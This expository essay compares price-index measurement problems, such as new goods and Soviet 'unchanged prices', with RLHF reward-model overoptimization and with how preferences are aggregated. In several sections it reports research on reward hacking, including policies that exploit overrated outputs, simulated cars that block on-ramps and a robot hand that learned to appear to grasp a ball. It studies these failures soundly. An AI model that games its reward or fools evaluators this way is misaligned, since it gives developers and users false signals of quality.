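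Shoppers also select among new products, but they choose by what a product is worth to them. Suppose firms launch 100 new products, and only five are worth their price to anyone. Few people buy any of the other 95 twice, and shops soon stop stocking them. The five that survive leave their buyers better off, so a price index that omits them understates the gain. In RLHF, an output becomes more likely because its estimated value is high, whether or not anyone would find it worth paying for. The new outputs that become common are therefore disproportionately ones that the reward model overrates, even if it has no bias towards novelty. A rising reward score then overstates the gain from new outputs, which is the opposite of the price index's error.

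### A 1926 price for a 1934 machine

For more than twenty years, the Soviet state similarly rewarded its factories for raising an index number. Harrison (1998), in *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, reconstructs the system from the archives of the planning commission and the statistical office.

Planners could set targets for coal, steel, oil and electricity in tons or kilowatt-hours. Most factories made too many different things for that, so planners added up their output in rubles. They could not use current prices, because prices were rising fast and a factory could have met its target simply by charging more. From the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, they valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". This was meant to be a Laspeyres quantity index, with early prices as fixed weights. Nobody bought or sold anything at these prices. Planners used them to set targets and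 measure the results, which bonuses depended on.

A product that came out after 1927 had no 1926/27 price. Under the early rule, the factory had to use the product's price when mass production began, or its average price over the first three months. By the mid-1930s, only a fairly small number of products matched anything made in 1926/27. In 1934 alone, the authorities approved more than 39,000 unchanged prices, about 17,000 of them for machinery.

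The rule produced high prices for two reasons. General inflation had raised all costs since 1927, and a product costs most to make at the start, when volumes are low and workers are still learning. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 pumps a year with an unchanged price of 100 rubles. It then brings out a new model that costs 200 rubles in its first three months. A year later, the new pump takes no more work to make than the old one did. If the factory now makes 1,000 of them a year, its official output has doubled, even if the new pump is no better.

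Buyers in a market would have refused to pay double for the same pump, but the Soviet state guaranteed that factories could sell whatever they made. The economist Joseph Berliner described "simulated innovation", in which a factory relaunched an old product with trivial changes to get a higher price. Harrison found no direct evidence of pure simulation before 1950, and argues that the system limited manipulation. Factories could not raise the unchanged prices of their existing products, so to inflate their figures they had to change something, or appear to, which took some effort.

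### Reform, abolition and return

The planners knew about the problem. In a reform completed in 1935, they replaced the factories' own prices with a single list for each ministry and introduced a new rule for new products:

unchanged price = current price of the new product ÷ (current price of a similar product / its unchanged price).

Suppose a new machine cost 300 rubles in 1935, and a similar one had risen from 100 rubles in 1926/27 to 200. The rule would remove that doubling and give the new machine an unchanged price of 150. But the factory chose the similar product, and nobody had defined "similar". It could pick a machine that first came out in 1934, with an unchanged price of 190 and a current price of 200. The new machine's unchanged price would then be 285. Once approved, the new machine could serve as the comparison for the next one.

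Prices that were already too high were just as hard to correct. According to a 1934 document, the unchanged prices of new metal products were four to five times import prices or more, compared with about one and a half times for metal products in general. But officials worked under a rule that revisions should not normally change a ministry's total output by more than 1 percent, because the government had already published growth figures and issued plans based on the old prices. They could cut the price of furniture, for example, only because they were also raising the prices of sawn timber and plywood.

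The planning chief Nikolai Voznesensky finally moved the plans to current wholesale prices in 1949 and used a price index to remove any price increases made after the targets were set. He lost his post that March and was later executed, though any connection with the reform is speculative. From 1953, planners again used unchanged prices, those of 1952.

The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) explains why the bias persisted. Inflated output figures helped managers earn bonuses and gave factories more money for wages and investment. Superiors judged the ministries by the same figures, and the leadership could publish impressive growth rates. Buyers of overpriced machines lost out, but they had no say over the index.

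### How large the Soviet error was

In 1977, Soviet industrial output officially grew by 5.7 percent, above the planned 5.6 percent, and all but two industrial ministries met their plans. Yet more than two-thirds of the commodities with published production figures fell short of their targets. The CIA attributes this discrepancy mainly to the pricing of new products, and secondarily to counting materials again at each stage of production.

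The total could still have been right despite these figures, since many products could have narrowly missed their targets while a few large ones did well. The CIA's own index, built mostly from physical quantities, showed growth of 4.0 percent a year for 1976 to 1978, against an official 5.0 percent. For machinery in 1966 to 1970, the gap was wider, at 7.0 percent against 11.7 percent. But a count of machines misses improvements in their quality, so some of the gap may reflect real progress.

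Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, describes the bias from new products in Soviet statistics as unusual only in its direction, since it overstated growth, whereas Western statistics tend to understate it. Official figures show industrial output rising 17-fold between 1928 and 1955, after a correction for small workshops missing from the early data. The most comparable independent estimates show a five- to sevenfold rise, which implies that the official "unchanged prices" contained hidden inflation of 150 to 200 percent.

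The error did not always go in that direction. Officially, machinery output rose tenfold between 1928 and 1937, when new products were especially common, but the best independent estimate is a 13-fold increase. Machinery prices were falling in those years, so later models entered the index at lower prices than earlier ones. The same thing happened with weapons during the war. Official defence output in 1944 was 3.1 times its 1940 level, but an estimate at constant prewar prices gives 3.9 times. Correcting the error also changes some national totals only modestly. If a tenth of machine types were new each year, correcting their prices for rising costs lowers the official 1932 index of national income (1928 = 100) from 186 to 173.

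A high starting price was not necessarily a mistake. In Hicks's method, the right earlier price for a new product is its reservation price, which is above the price at which it first sells. Harrison points out that, by this standard, the Soviet prices were too high only if inflation since 1926/27 had exceeded that gap, and nobody could observe whether it had. The clearer fault was that the weights never changed afterwards, so new products kept their high starting prices after they had become cheap to make, and old products kept their low ones after they had become expensive.

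The Soviet case therefore supports the reversal but doesn't show that it always happens. Rewarding an index gave factories a reason to look for whatever the index overvalued, and how much they found depended on how prices were moving at the time.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Soviet managers gamed their targets knowingly, but a language model can learn to game its score without understanding that it is doing so, because training favors whatever scores well. Researchers call the result overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops improving and then falls.

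Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, carried out the classic measurements. Human judgments were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the annotators, and its scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance from the starting model, the true scores closely followed

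best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the penalty in RLHF). In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Meanwhile, the smaller reward model's own scores went on rising. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they held up better.

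Random error alone would not make the true score fall. Suppose true scores and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The true score is then, on average, half the measured score, so an answer measured at 4 has an average true score of 2. Stronger selection always raises the true score on average, but by less than it raises the measured score. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the fall comes from outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length.

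A small example shows how rare outputs can cause a rise followed by a fall. Suppose one in 100 of a model's answers is of a novel kind. The reward model scores the familiar answers perfectly, and their true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The novel answers all have a true value of −1, and their scores contain random errors with standard deviation 2.

| Answers to choose from | Average best score, familiar | Average best score, novel |
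|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

With 1,000 answers, the highest-scoring answer is usually familiar and has a true value above 3. With a million, it is almost always novel, with a score of nearly 7 and a true value of −1, so a developer who watched only the scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

An ordinary accuracy test would give little warning either. The scores in this example have a correlation of 0.98 with the true values across all the answers the model writes. More generally, a low average error does not guarantee that optimization will give a good result, because rare outputs hardly affect the average. If the starting model writes an answer once in a million times and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points, that adds only 0.001 to the average error, but training could make it the only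 answer the model gives.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some starting policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing that proxy and getting a worse true result than the starting policy did. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which go together in normal traffic. But the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

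Dropping the separate reward model, as direct preference optimization does, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the results of such methods rose and fell according to the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that wordiness, agreeing with the user and made-up reasoning together widen the gap between score and quality.

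### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The improvement over the starting model can then be no more than

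σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where K is the allowed KL distance, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt.

The second limit comes from the same arithmetic as the best of 100. Because the values are independent, comparisons contain no information about answers that were not compared, and the expected value of those answers stays at the average. A policy can therefore improve only by favouring answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. With p at 1, 600 comparisons allow an improvement of up to 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow up to 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third.

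Real reward models generalize to answers that nobody compared, so the formula may not apply to them. Aouad and colleagues tested it by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the annotators and training much smaller models on its choices. For each amount of data, up to 300,000 comparisons, they found the highest true score that best-of-n sampling could reach. A curve based on the square root of ln M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation, while a straight line in M fit far worse. For the smallest model, ln M without the square root fit about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of sharply diminishing returns.

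The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Stopping earlier gives up improvement that the data could support, while going further risks overoptimization. But this advice covers only how K should grow. The researchers located the peak using the true scores, which a developer working with human preferences doesn't have.

### What an unlikely answer has to score

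The standard remedy is the penalty on distance from the starting model, which favours familiar outputs by design. How strongly it does so follows from the formula for the ideal policy, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Since that policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is once more the penalty coefficient, outputs A and B end up equally likely if

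r(B) − r(A) = β × ln(original probability of A / original probability of B).

If B was originally a million times less likely than A, the logarithm is 13.8, so B needs an extra score of 13.8β just to draw level. The Bradley–Terry formula translates that gap into the share of people who would have to prefer B:

| β | Extra score needed | Share preferring B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 80% |
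| 0.5 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 13.8 | 99.9999% |

A factor of a million is less extreme than it sounds. In a 200-token answer, a consistently unusual style would produce it by making each token on average about 7 percent less likely than its counterpart in the other answer.

The penalty depends only on how unlikely an output originally was, not on whether its score is correct. With β at 0.5, it would hold back an answer that 99 out of 100 people prefer if that answer was originally a million times less likely than the alternative. With β at 0.1, an equally unlikely answer overcomes the penalty if the reward model overrates it by 2 points. No single β avoids both errors, because a strong penalty restores the price index's original bias, in which new things count for too little, and a weak one leaves the Soviet bias in place.

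In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on the details of training.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different measure of distance, the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. It is the average of (new probability / original probability − 1) over the outputs of the new policy. If a policy always gives an answer that originally had a one-in-a-million chance, its KL distance is 13.8, but its χ² distance is almost a million. They prove that if the proxy's correlation with the true reward is r under the starting policy, then

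true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

with both gains in standard deviations. For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy score has risen by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

They also apply the penalty to the situations a policy brings about, and not just to its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, where the proxy put the cost of insulin first, a policy could give slightly less insulin each time. Every single dose was close to normal, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers once, the two versions of the penalty are the same. These are the median true rewards, with the last two columns in thousands and higher numbers better:

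| Training | Chatbot | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.4 | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.2 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | 16.8 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | 16.9 | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | Not tested | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Any of the penalties is far better than none. χ² is barely better than KL for the chatbot, and the large difference for glucose comes mostly from penalizing situations. The figures also overstate how well every penalty works, because the researchers report the strength that gave the best true reward. χ² grows much faster than KL for rare outputs, so it would probably hold back good new answers even more.

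### Assuming the worst

A more selective approach, called pessimism, penalizes uncertainty instead of unlikelihood. A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and, for each answer, use the lowest score or subtract some multiple of the scores' spread.

In the earlier example of medical answers, four formulas fitted the comparisons equally well but scored answer D, which had 1 fact and 4 citations, at −2, +1, −0.5 and −5 relative to C. A pessimistic system would use −5 and keep C. It would reject D because the comparisons leave D's value open, whereas a KL penalty would not discourage D if the starting model often wrote such answers. Hausman's straight-line demand curve is similar to pessimism in that it is designed to give a low estimate of a new good's value where there are no data.

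A 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, cited by Aouad and colleagues, supports this. It shows that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right outputs. But the method works only if the reward models disagree when they are wrong. Models built from the same language model and the same comparisons may share a mistake, and then their agreement looks like certainty. The title of another 2023 paper in the same reference list, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

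Pessimism also has drawbacks when it works as intended. If citations were what people valued, D would be better than C, and the system would never learn that. Training and running several reward models costs more than using one, and someone must still decide how pessimistic the system should be.

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies similar caution to rewards that people write by hand. The system treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot that will cross lawns and pavements, and the robot then meets a frozen pond. The reward has no term for ice, so read literally it gives ice a value of zero, and the shortest route leads across the pond. But a designer who had never thought of ice would have written the same reward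 whether ice was harmless or disastrous. The robot should therefore treat the value of ice as unknown, and a cautious robot would go around.

This is close to what a statistician does on finding that a new good has no earlier price. But the system needs a description of the situations the designer had in mind and a list of features that includes ice. A reward model for text has no such list. The system must also consider many possible true rewards, which takes a lot of computation.

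### Asking people again

Penalties and pessimism keep a policy away from outputs whose value is unknown, but new comparisons can reveal that value. The developer trains the policy for a while, asks annotators to compare its new outputs, retrains the reward model on their choices, and then resumes training the policy. Annotators now reject answers that the first reward model overrated and choose good new ones.

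Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β are the same in every round, the final true score is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Using k rounds instead of one adds βd ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Extra rounds do not reduce the part of the error that α captures, such as the effect of purely random noise.

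*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds directly, again with a reward model in place of people. Overoptimization diminished from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Continuing each round from the latest policy is closer to chaining an index than restarting from the original policy, which was the most reliable method but left less room for optimization.

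Voznesensky's reform would have worked in much the same way. Harrison argues that planning in current prices could have limited the rewards for overpriced new products, because each general revision of prices would have removed their advantage. But the revisions would have had to be frequent, and the actual ones came in 1936, 1949 and 1966. A developer has no published growth figures to protect, but has to pay for every new round of comparisons. Until the next round, the policy keeps exploiting the old reward model.

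New comparisons also help only if annotators can recognize what is wrong with the new outputs. In the experiments with artificial annotators, the labels were correct by definition or contained only random errors. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. If annotators can't tell the difference, every new round of comparisons will reinforce the mistake.

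## Whose preferences the single number represents

Annotators who recognize every flaw in an answer may still disagree about which flaws matter. A developer who turns their choices into one score combines many people's preferences, as does a statistical agency that turns millions of household budgets into one price index. Both have to decide, deliberately or not, how much each person counts.

### Counting dollars or counting households

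Suppose one household spends $8,000 a month and another spends $2,000, and each spends $800 on food. Food prices then rise by 10 percent, while other prices stay the same. Each household needs another $80 a month to buy what it bought before, which is 1 percent of the richer household's spending and 4 percent of the poorer one's.

A national index starts from total spending. Together the two households spend $1,600 of their $10,000 on food, so the index rises by 1.6 percent. This is an average of 1 and 4 percent in which the richer household counts four times as much, because it spends four times as much. Economists call such an index plutocratic. A democratic index counts the households equally and rises by 2.5 percent. *Democratic Aggregation* (Martin, 2022) traces the democratic version to a 1959 paper by Sigbert Prais.

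If the government raises both households' incomes in line with the index, they receive these monthly amounts:

| | Richer household | Poorer household | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | $80 | $80 | $160 |
| Plutocratic index, 1.6% | $128 | $32 | $160 |
| Democratic index, 2.5% | $200 | $50 | $250 |

The plutocratic index gives the right total but divides it badly between households. The democratic index costs more and still leaves the poorer household $30 short. Franklin Fisher (2005), in *Price Index Aggregation*, argues that neither is satisfactory except in very special circumstances, because the right weights depend on value judgements about the distribution of income. Robert Pollak, in *The social cost of living index*, makes those judgements explicit. The statistician writes down a social welfare function, a formula that ranks situations by how well off each household is. The index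 then compares the least total spending needed to reach the same social welfare at the old and new prices.

The choice of weights matters only when prices rise fastest for goods that take a larger share of poor households' budgets than of rich ones', or the reverse. Martin found that from December 2002 to June 2021, a democratic version of the American consumer price index would have risen only about 0.08 percentage points a year faster than the plutocratic one. With a Törnqvist formula and monthly spending data, the gap was 0.19 points, but much of that came from large, rare purchases such as cars.

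Suppose every household pays $1,000 a month in rent and buys a $25,000 car once every 50 months. Over time, each household spends a third of its budget on cars. But in any one month, one household in 50 spends 96 percent of its budget on a car and the other 49 spend nothing on cars, so the average share is under 2 percent. A monthly democratic index would give car prices almost no weight, even though all the households are alike. Martin recommends counting the use people get from a car each month, or grouping similar households before averaging. When households were grouped into fifths by income or spending, the gap shrank to about 0.05 points.

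Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes indices with democratic weights, which it still describes as in development. By these indices, household costs rose 3.9 percent in the year to September 2026, while the consumer price index rose 3.5 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from housing and household services, partly because the consumer price index leaves out council tax and mortgage interest. Costs rose 4.1 percent for low-income households and 3.7 percent for high-income ones. In the year to June, before the cap on energy prices rose, they had risen 2.7 percent for low-income households and 2.8 percent for high-income ones.

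### New products for richer buyers

*The unequal gains from product innovations* (Jaravel, 2017) found a larger gap in barcode data from American shops. From 2004 to 2013, annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for households earning more than $100,000 than for those earning less than $30,000. Over the nine years, the difference adds up to about 6 percent.

New products explain part of the gap. Economic growth and rising inequality increased demand for the things richer households buy, and firms responded by launching more products for those households. The added competition lowered the prices of existing products in the same parts of the market, as the minivan lowered the prices of rival vehicles. To check that demand was driving the launches, Jaravel used shifts in the national distribution of age and income, which individual manufacturers could hardly have caused. An index that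 leaves out new goods therefore misses more of the gains of the rich than of the poor.

Such gaps affect other statistics too. In *Distributional Consumer Price Indices*, Jaravel (2024) calculated a separate price index for each income group and found that real income inequality in the United States grew about 45 percent faster between 2002 and 2019 than it appears to when everyone's income is adjusted by the same index.

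Even separate indices can hide differences if they are based on broad categories. Poorer households tend to buy cheaper versions of the same goods, and according to *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (2026), prices rose much faster for the cheap versions than for the expensive ones between late 2021 and late 2023. A statistician who applies one inflation rate for bread to everybody will miss this difference. The underlying difficulty, which the National Research Council described in 2002, is that the American agency surveys households about their budgets but collects prices from shops, so it can't link the prices to the people who pay them.

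*Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity* (Gindelsky and Martin, 2025) suggests a smaller gap. It uses the national accounts, which include health care paid for by the government and bank services that customers pay for indirectly. From 2000 to 2023, inflation averaged 2.28 percent a year for the poorest fifth of Americans and 2.21 percent for the richest fifth. In comparable figures based on the consumer price index, the rates were 2.76 and 2.47 percent. After 2012, the richest tenth had higher inflation than the poorest tenth, mainly because the price of financial services rose quickly. But the method assumes that everyone faces the same price changes within a category, so it can't detect the differences that appear in barcode data. The two sets of results are compatible, and a full account would need both the broader coverage of the national accounts and the detail of the barcode data.

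### Many who gain a little and some who lose a lot

In a pooled reward model, every comparison counts once, whoever made it, so annotators who complete more comparisons have more influence. Their influence doesn't depend on wealth, but it also depends only slightly on how much a choice matters to them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, demonstrate this with two groups of people and two options. Suppose the options are a plain answer to a medical question and the same answer with a joke in it. For 70 percent of people, the joke adds 1 to their utility. The other 30 percent find it very upsetting and lose 10. Average utility changes by

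0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3,

so people are on average much worse off with the joke.

Now suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Those who like the joke choose it 73 percent of the time, and those who hate it almost never do. The joke therefore wins 0.7 × 73 percent, or about 51 percent, of all comparisons. A single score fitted to these choices puts the answer with the joke 0.05 above the plain one. The same calculation for other sizes of loss gives these results:

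| Loss to the 30 percent | Average change in utility | Choices for the joke | Fitted score of the joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

A person's loss can grow without limit, but their rejection rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Someone who loses 3 already rejects the joke in 95 percent of comparisons, so a larger loss can raise that rate by only about 5 percentage points. The last two rows would be practically impossible to tell apart with any realistic number of comparisons, although one loss is ten times the other. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, and with only two people and two options, no method can recover the average utility for every possible population.

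Comparisons carry some information about intensity, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. If 65 percent of people liked the joke instead of 70, it would win only 47.5 percent of comparisons, and the minority's strong preference would prevail. Aouad and colleagues show how this works for a reward model that adds up weighted features, when the differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to a weighted average of individuals' own weights. Each person counts in proportion to their average value of p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing one answer over the other. The product is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely to be chosen, 0.09 when the person chooses one answer 90 percent of the time, and about 0.01 at 99 percent.

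Aouad and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that the method ignores the people who care most. In their formula, a person whose preferences become ten times stronger eventually gets about a tenth of the weight, so that person's total influence levels off instead of falling to zero. In the example, the upset 30 percent still cast nearly all of their votes against the joke, but they can't cast more than that.

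A developer can learn more by asking how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that collecting this information, for example by asking how much people would pay for a better answer, produced models that people preferred. But willingness to pay depends on wealth, which would bring back the plutocratic weights of a price index. The paper suggests that future work give people a fixed budget, which would remove most of this problem if everyone's budget were the same.

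### Matching the majority instead of the percentages

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which needs no new data. The standard method fits scores to the percentage of people who chose each answer, whereas the sign estimator fits them only so that the answer most people chose gets the higher score.

This method recovers the correct order of the answers by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that people are as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it. When two answers have the same average utility, symmetric disagreement splits the choices evenly. If one answer is better on average, a majority chooses it. The method doesn't recover how much better that answer is. The standard method can get the order wrong even when tastes follow a normal distribution, a symmetric distribution that economists often assume.

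Disagreement about the joke, by contrast, is lopsided. Its average is −2.3, and the people who like it are 3.3 above that while those who hate it are 7.7 below. The joke still wins 51 percent of comparisons, and the sign estimator would also score it higher, so it doesn't fix the example that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem.

The sign estimator did better than the standard method in the researchers' experiment. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, imitated 200 people using their responses to a long survey, and estimated how likely each person was to choose one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers calculated a set of feature weights for each imitated person, then tried to recover the average from simulated choices. The angle between the fitted and the true average weights fell from 63 degrees with the standard method to 41 degrees with the sign estimator,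 where 90 degrees would mean no relation. The share of pairs in which the fitted score favoured the wrong answer fell from about 12 percent to 8 percent. The researchers hadn't made the disagreement symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But the imitated people disagreed rather little, since two people's probabilities differed by 10 percent on average, and real people may differ in ways that suit the method less well.

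### Majorities and cycles

Following the majority in each pair doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose Ana ranks three colors red, blue, green from best to worst, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Then red beats blue by two votes to one, blue beats green by two to one, and green beats red by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Each person's preferences are consistent, but no set of scores can put red above blue, blue above green and green above red.

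Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle. With three people and three options, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18 if all rankings are equally likely. But language models can give far more than three answers, and the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number grows. The proof allows some answers to be better than others, but assumes that their advantages stay within fixed limits however many answers there are. This may be reasonable for poems, but it doesn't suit an arithmetic question with one right answer. A cycle among a few mediocre answers would also do little harm. More importantly, under the same assumptions, the chance that some answer beats all the others approaches zero.

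When some option does beat all the others, a pooled fit may still rank another one first. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores put the options in order of their average share of wins. In voting theory this is the Borda count, as Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Suppose two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. The numbers of votes are then:

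| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | | 2 |

Blue beats both other colours, but red has the most votes in total. If nobody had asked about green, blue would have come first.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. They drew 2,048 comparisons from simulated people with these preferences. After standard RLHF, the model almost always answered red. When the researchers left green out, it answered blue.

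They then trained another copy to approximate a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that an option drawn from it wins, on average, at least half the votes against an option drawn from any other lottery. In practice, the model is trained to produce answers that win people's votes against other sampled answers, without a reward model that gives each answer a fixed score. If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it, and this copy answered blue whether or not green was included. With the preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, it named each colour about a third of the time. The copy trained by standard RLHF always answered green, and the researchers regard that choice as arbitrary.

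Blue is less clearly the better answer in the first case. All five people rank red first or second, while two rank blue last. If those two strongly dislike blue and the other three hardly mind red, average utility is higher with red. The Borda count is sensitive to how far apart a person ranks two options, which is sometimes a useful sign of intensity, whereas a maximal lottery depends only on pairwise votes and would pick the joke in the medical answer every time. The random choice in a cycle also has a drawback, because a person who asks once gets only one of the three colours, which may be the one they like least.

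### Adding near-copies

An average share of wins also depends on how many similar options are in the data. Suppose the developer adds three more shades of blue, and everyone likes them exactly as much as the first. Votes between any two blues split evenly, so each shade gets 2.5. Red now has 2 votes against each of the four blues and 5 against green, a total of 13. Each blue has 2.5 votes against each of the other three, 3 against red and 3 against green, a total of 13.5, so blue moves ahead of red even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

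Procaccia and colleagues produced a reversal like this with text. They used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and to play three types of annotator who cared about these subjects to different degrees. With a reward model trained on the original comparisons, the romantic descriptions scored highest on average. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest. They built the example to show the problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often near-copies distort real training data. But the answers in real data usually come from language models, which tend to produce similar answers.

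The proposed remedy gives each answer a weight that depends on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then share a weight. In the Paris experiment, the average scores for the three subjects stayed roughly the same when near-copies were added. Maximal lotteries also protect against the effect of near-copies.

A fixed-basket price index needs no such correction for duplicates. If a shop adds a second brand of identical tea at the same price, customers divide their spending between the two brands, and tea's total weight stays the same. Comparison data has no automatic division like this, so the developer has to decide which answers count as similar and which possible answers to include, and those decisions change the weights.

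### Separate scores, votes or one standard

When people want different things for themselves, a developer can try to stop averaging their preferences. A reward model's score depends on both the prompt and the answer, so one model could in principle suit many kinds of people if the prompt specifies what each of them wants. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested how well current reward models do this. They assembled 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles and wrote prompts that each made one of the four the right choice. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

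The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.27 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In choices between two answers, the best was right 69.97 percent of the time. These are poor results for preferences that the prompt makes clear, and real users often don't state theirs. But the test covers only style, not conflicts over values, and language models wrote both the prompts and the answers.

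Another approach is to fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators. Aouad and colleagues tried this on their simulated people to estimate the average, using an algorithm that groups annotators by their choices. Two groups gave a better result than one pooled model, but three or five groups did worse, perhaps because each group had less data. The sign estimator did better than all of them.

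Price statisticians have long considered separate indices for different groups. An experimental index for older Americans rose by 15.9 percent between December 1990 and December 1995, compared with 14.7 percent for urban consumers in general. The difference arose mostly because older people spend more on medical care. The National Research Council warns that this index used the same prices for everyone, so it doesn't show whether prices rose at a different rate for the shops and brands older people use. The Council also points out that members of any group differ from one another, so the statistician still has to decide how to average them.

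Separate scores can't settle a decision that affects everyone at once, such as a rule for allocating donated kidneys. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose that developers first learn each person's or group's preferences, then state openly how to combine them. A developer could maximize a weighted sum of utilities, with a limit on the harm to any group. Alternatively, the system could follow a randomly chosen person's preferences or take a vote on each question.

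The example of the joke shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose everyone now reports their preference accurately:

| Rule | Who gets the joke | Average change in utility | Change for the 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group gets its own answer | Only those who like it | 0.7 | 0 |
| Highest average utility | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A random person decides for all | Everyone, 70% of the time | −1.6 | −7 |
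| Majority vote | Everyone | −2.3 | −10 |

Separate answers are clearly best here, but only because one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Among the other rules, maximizing average utility does best when the rules are judged by average utility. To apply it, the developer must know how strong people's preferences are and put them on a common scale, and ordinary comparisons reveal little about either. If people know that strong feelings count for more, they have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, nobody can gain by misreporting preferences when a random person decides or when people vote on each question. Spending also discourages exaggeration, because exaggerating costs money, but it gives the rich more influence.

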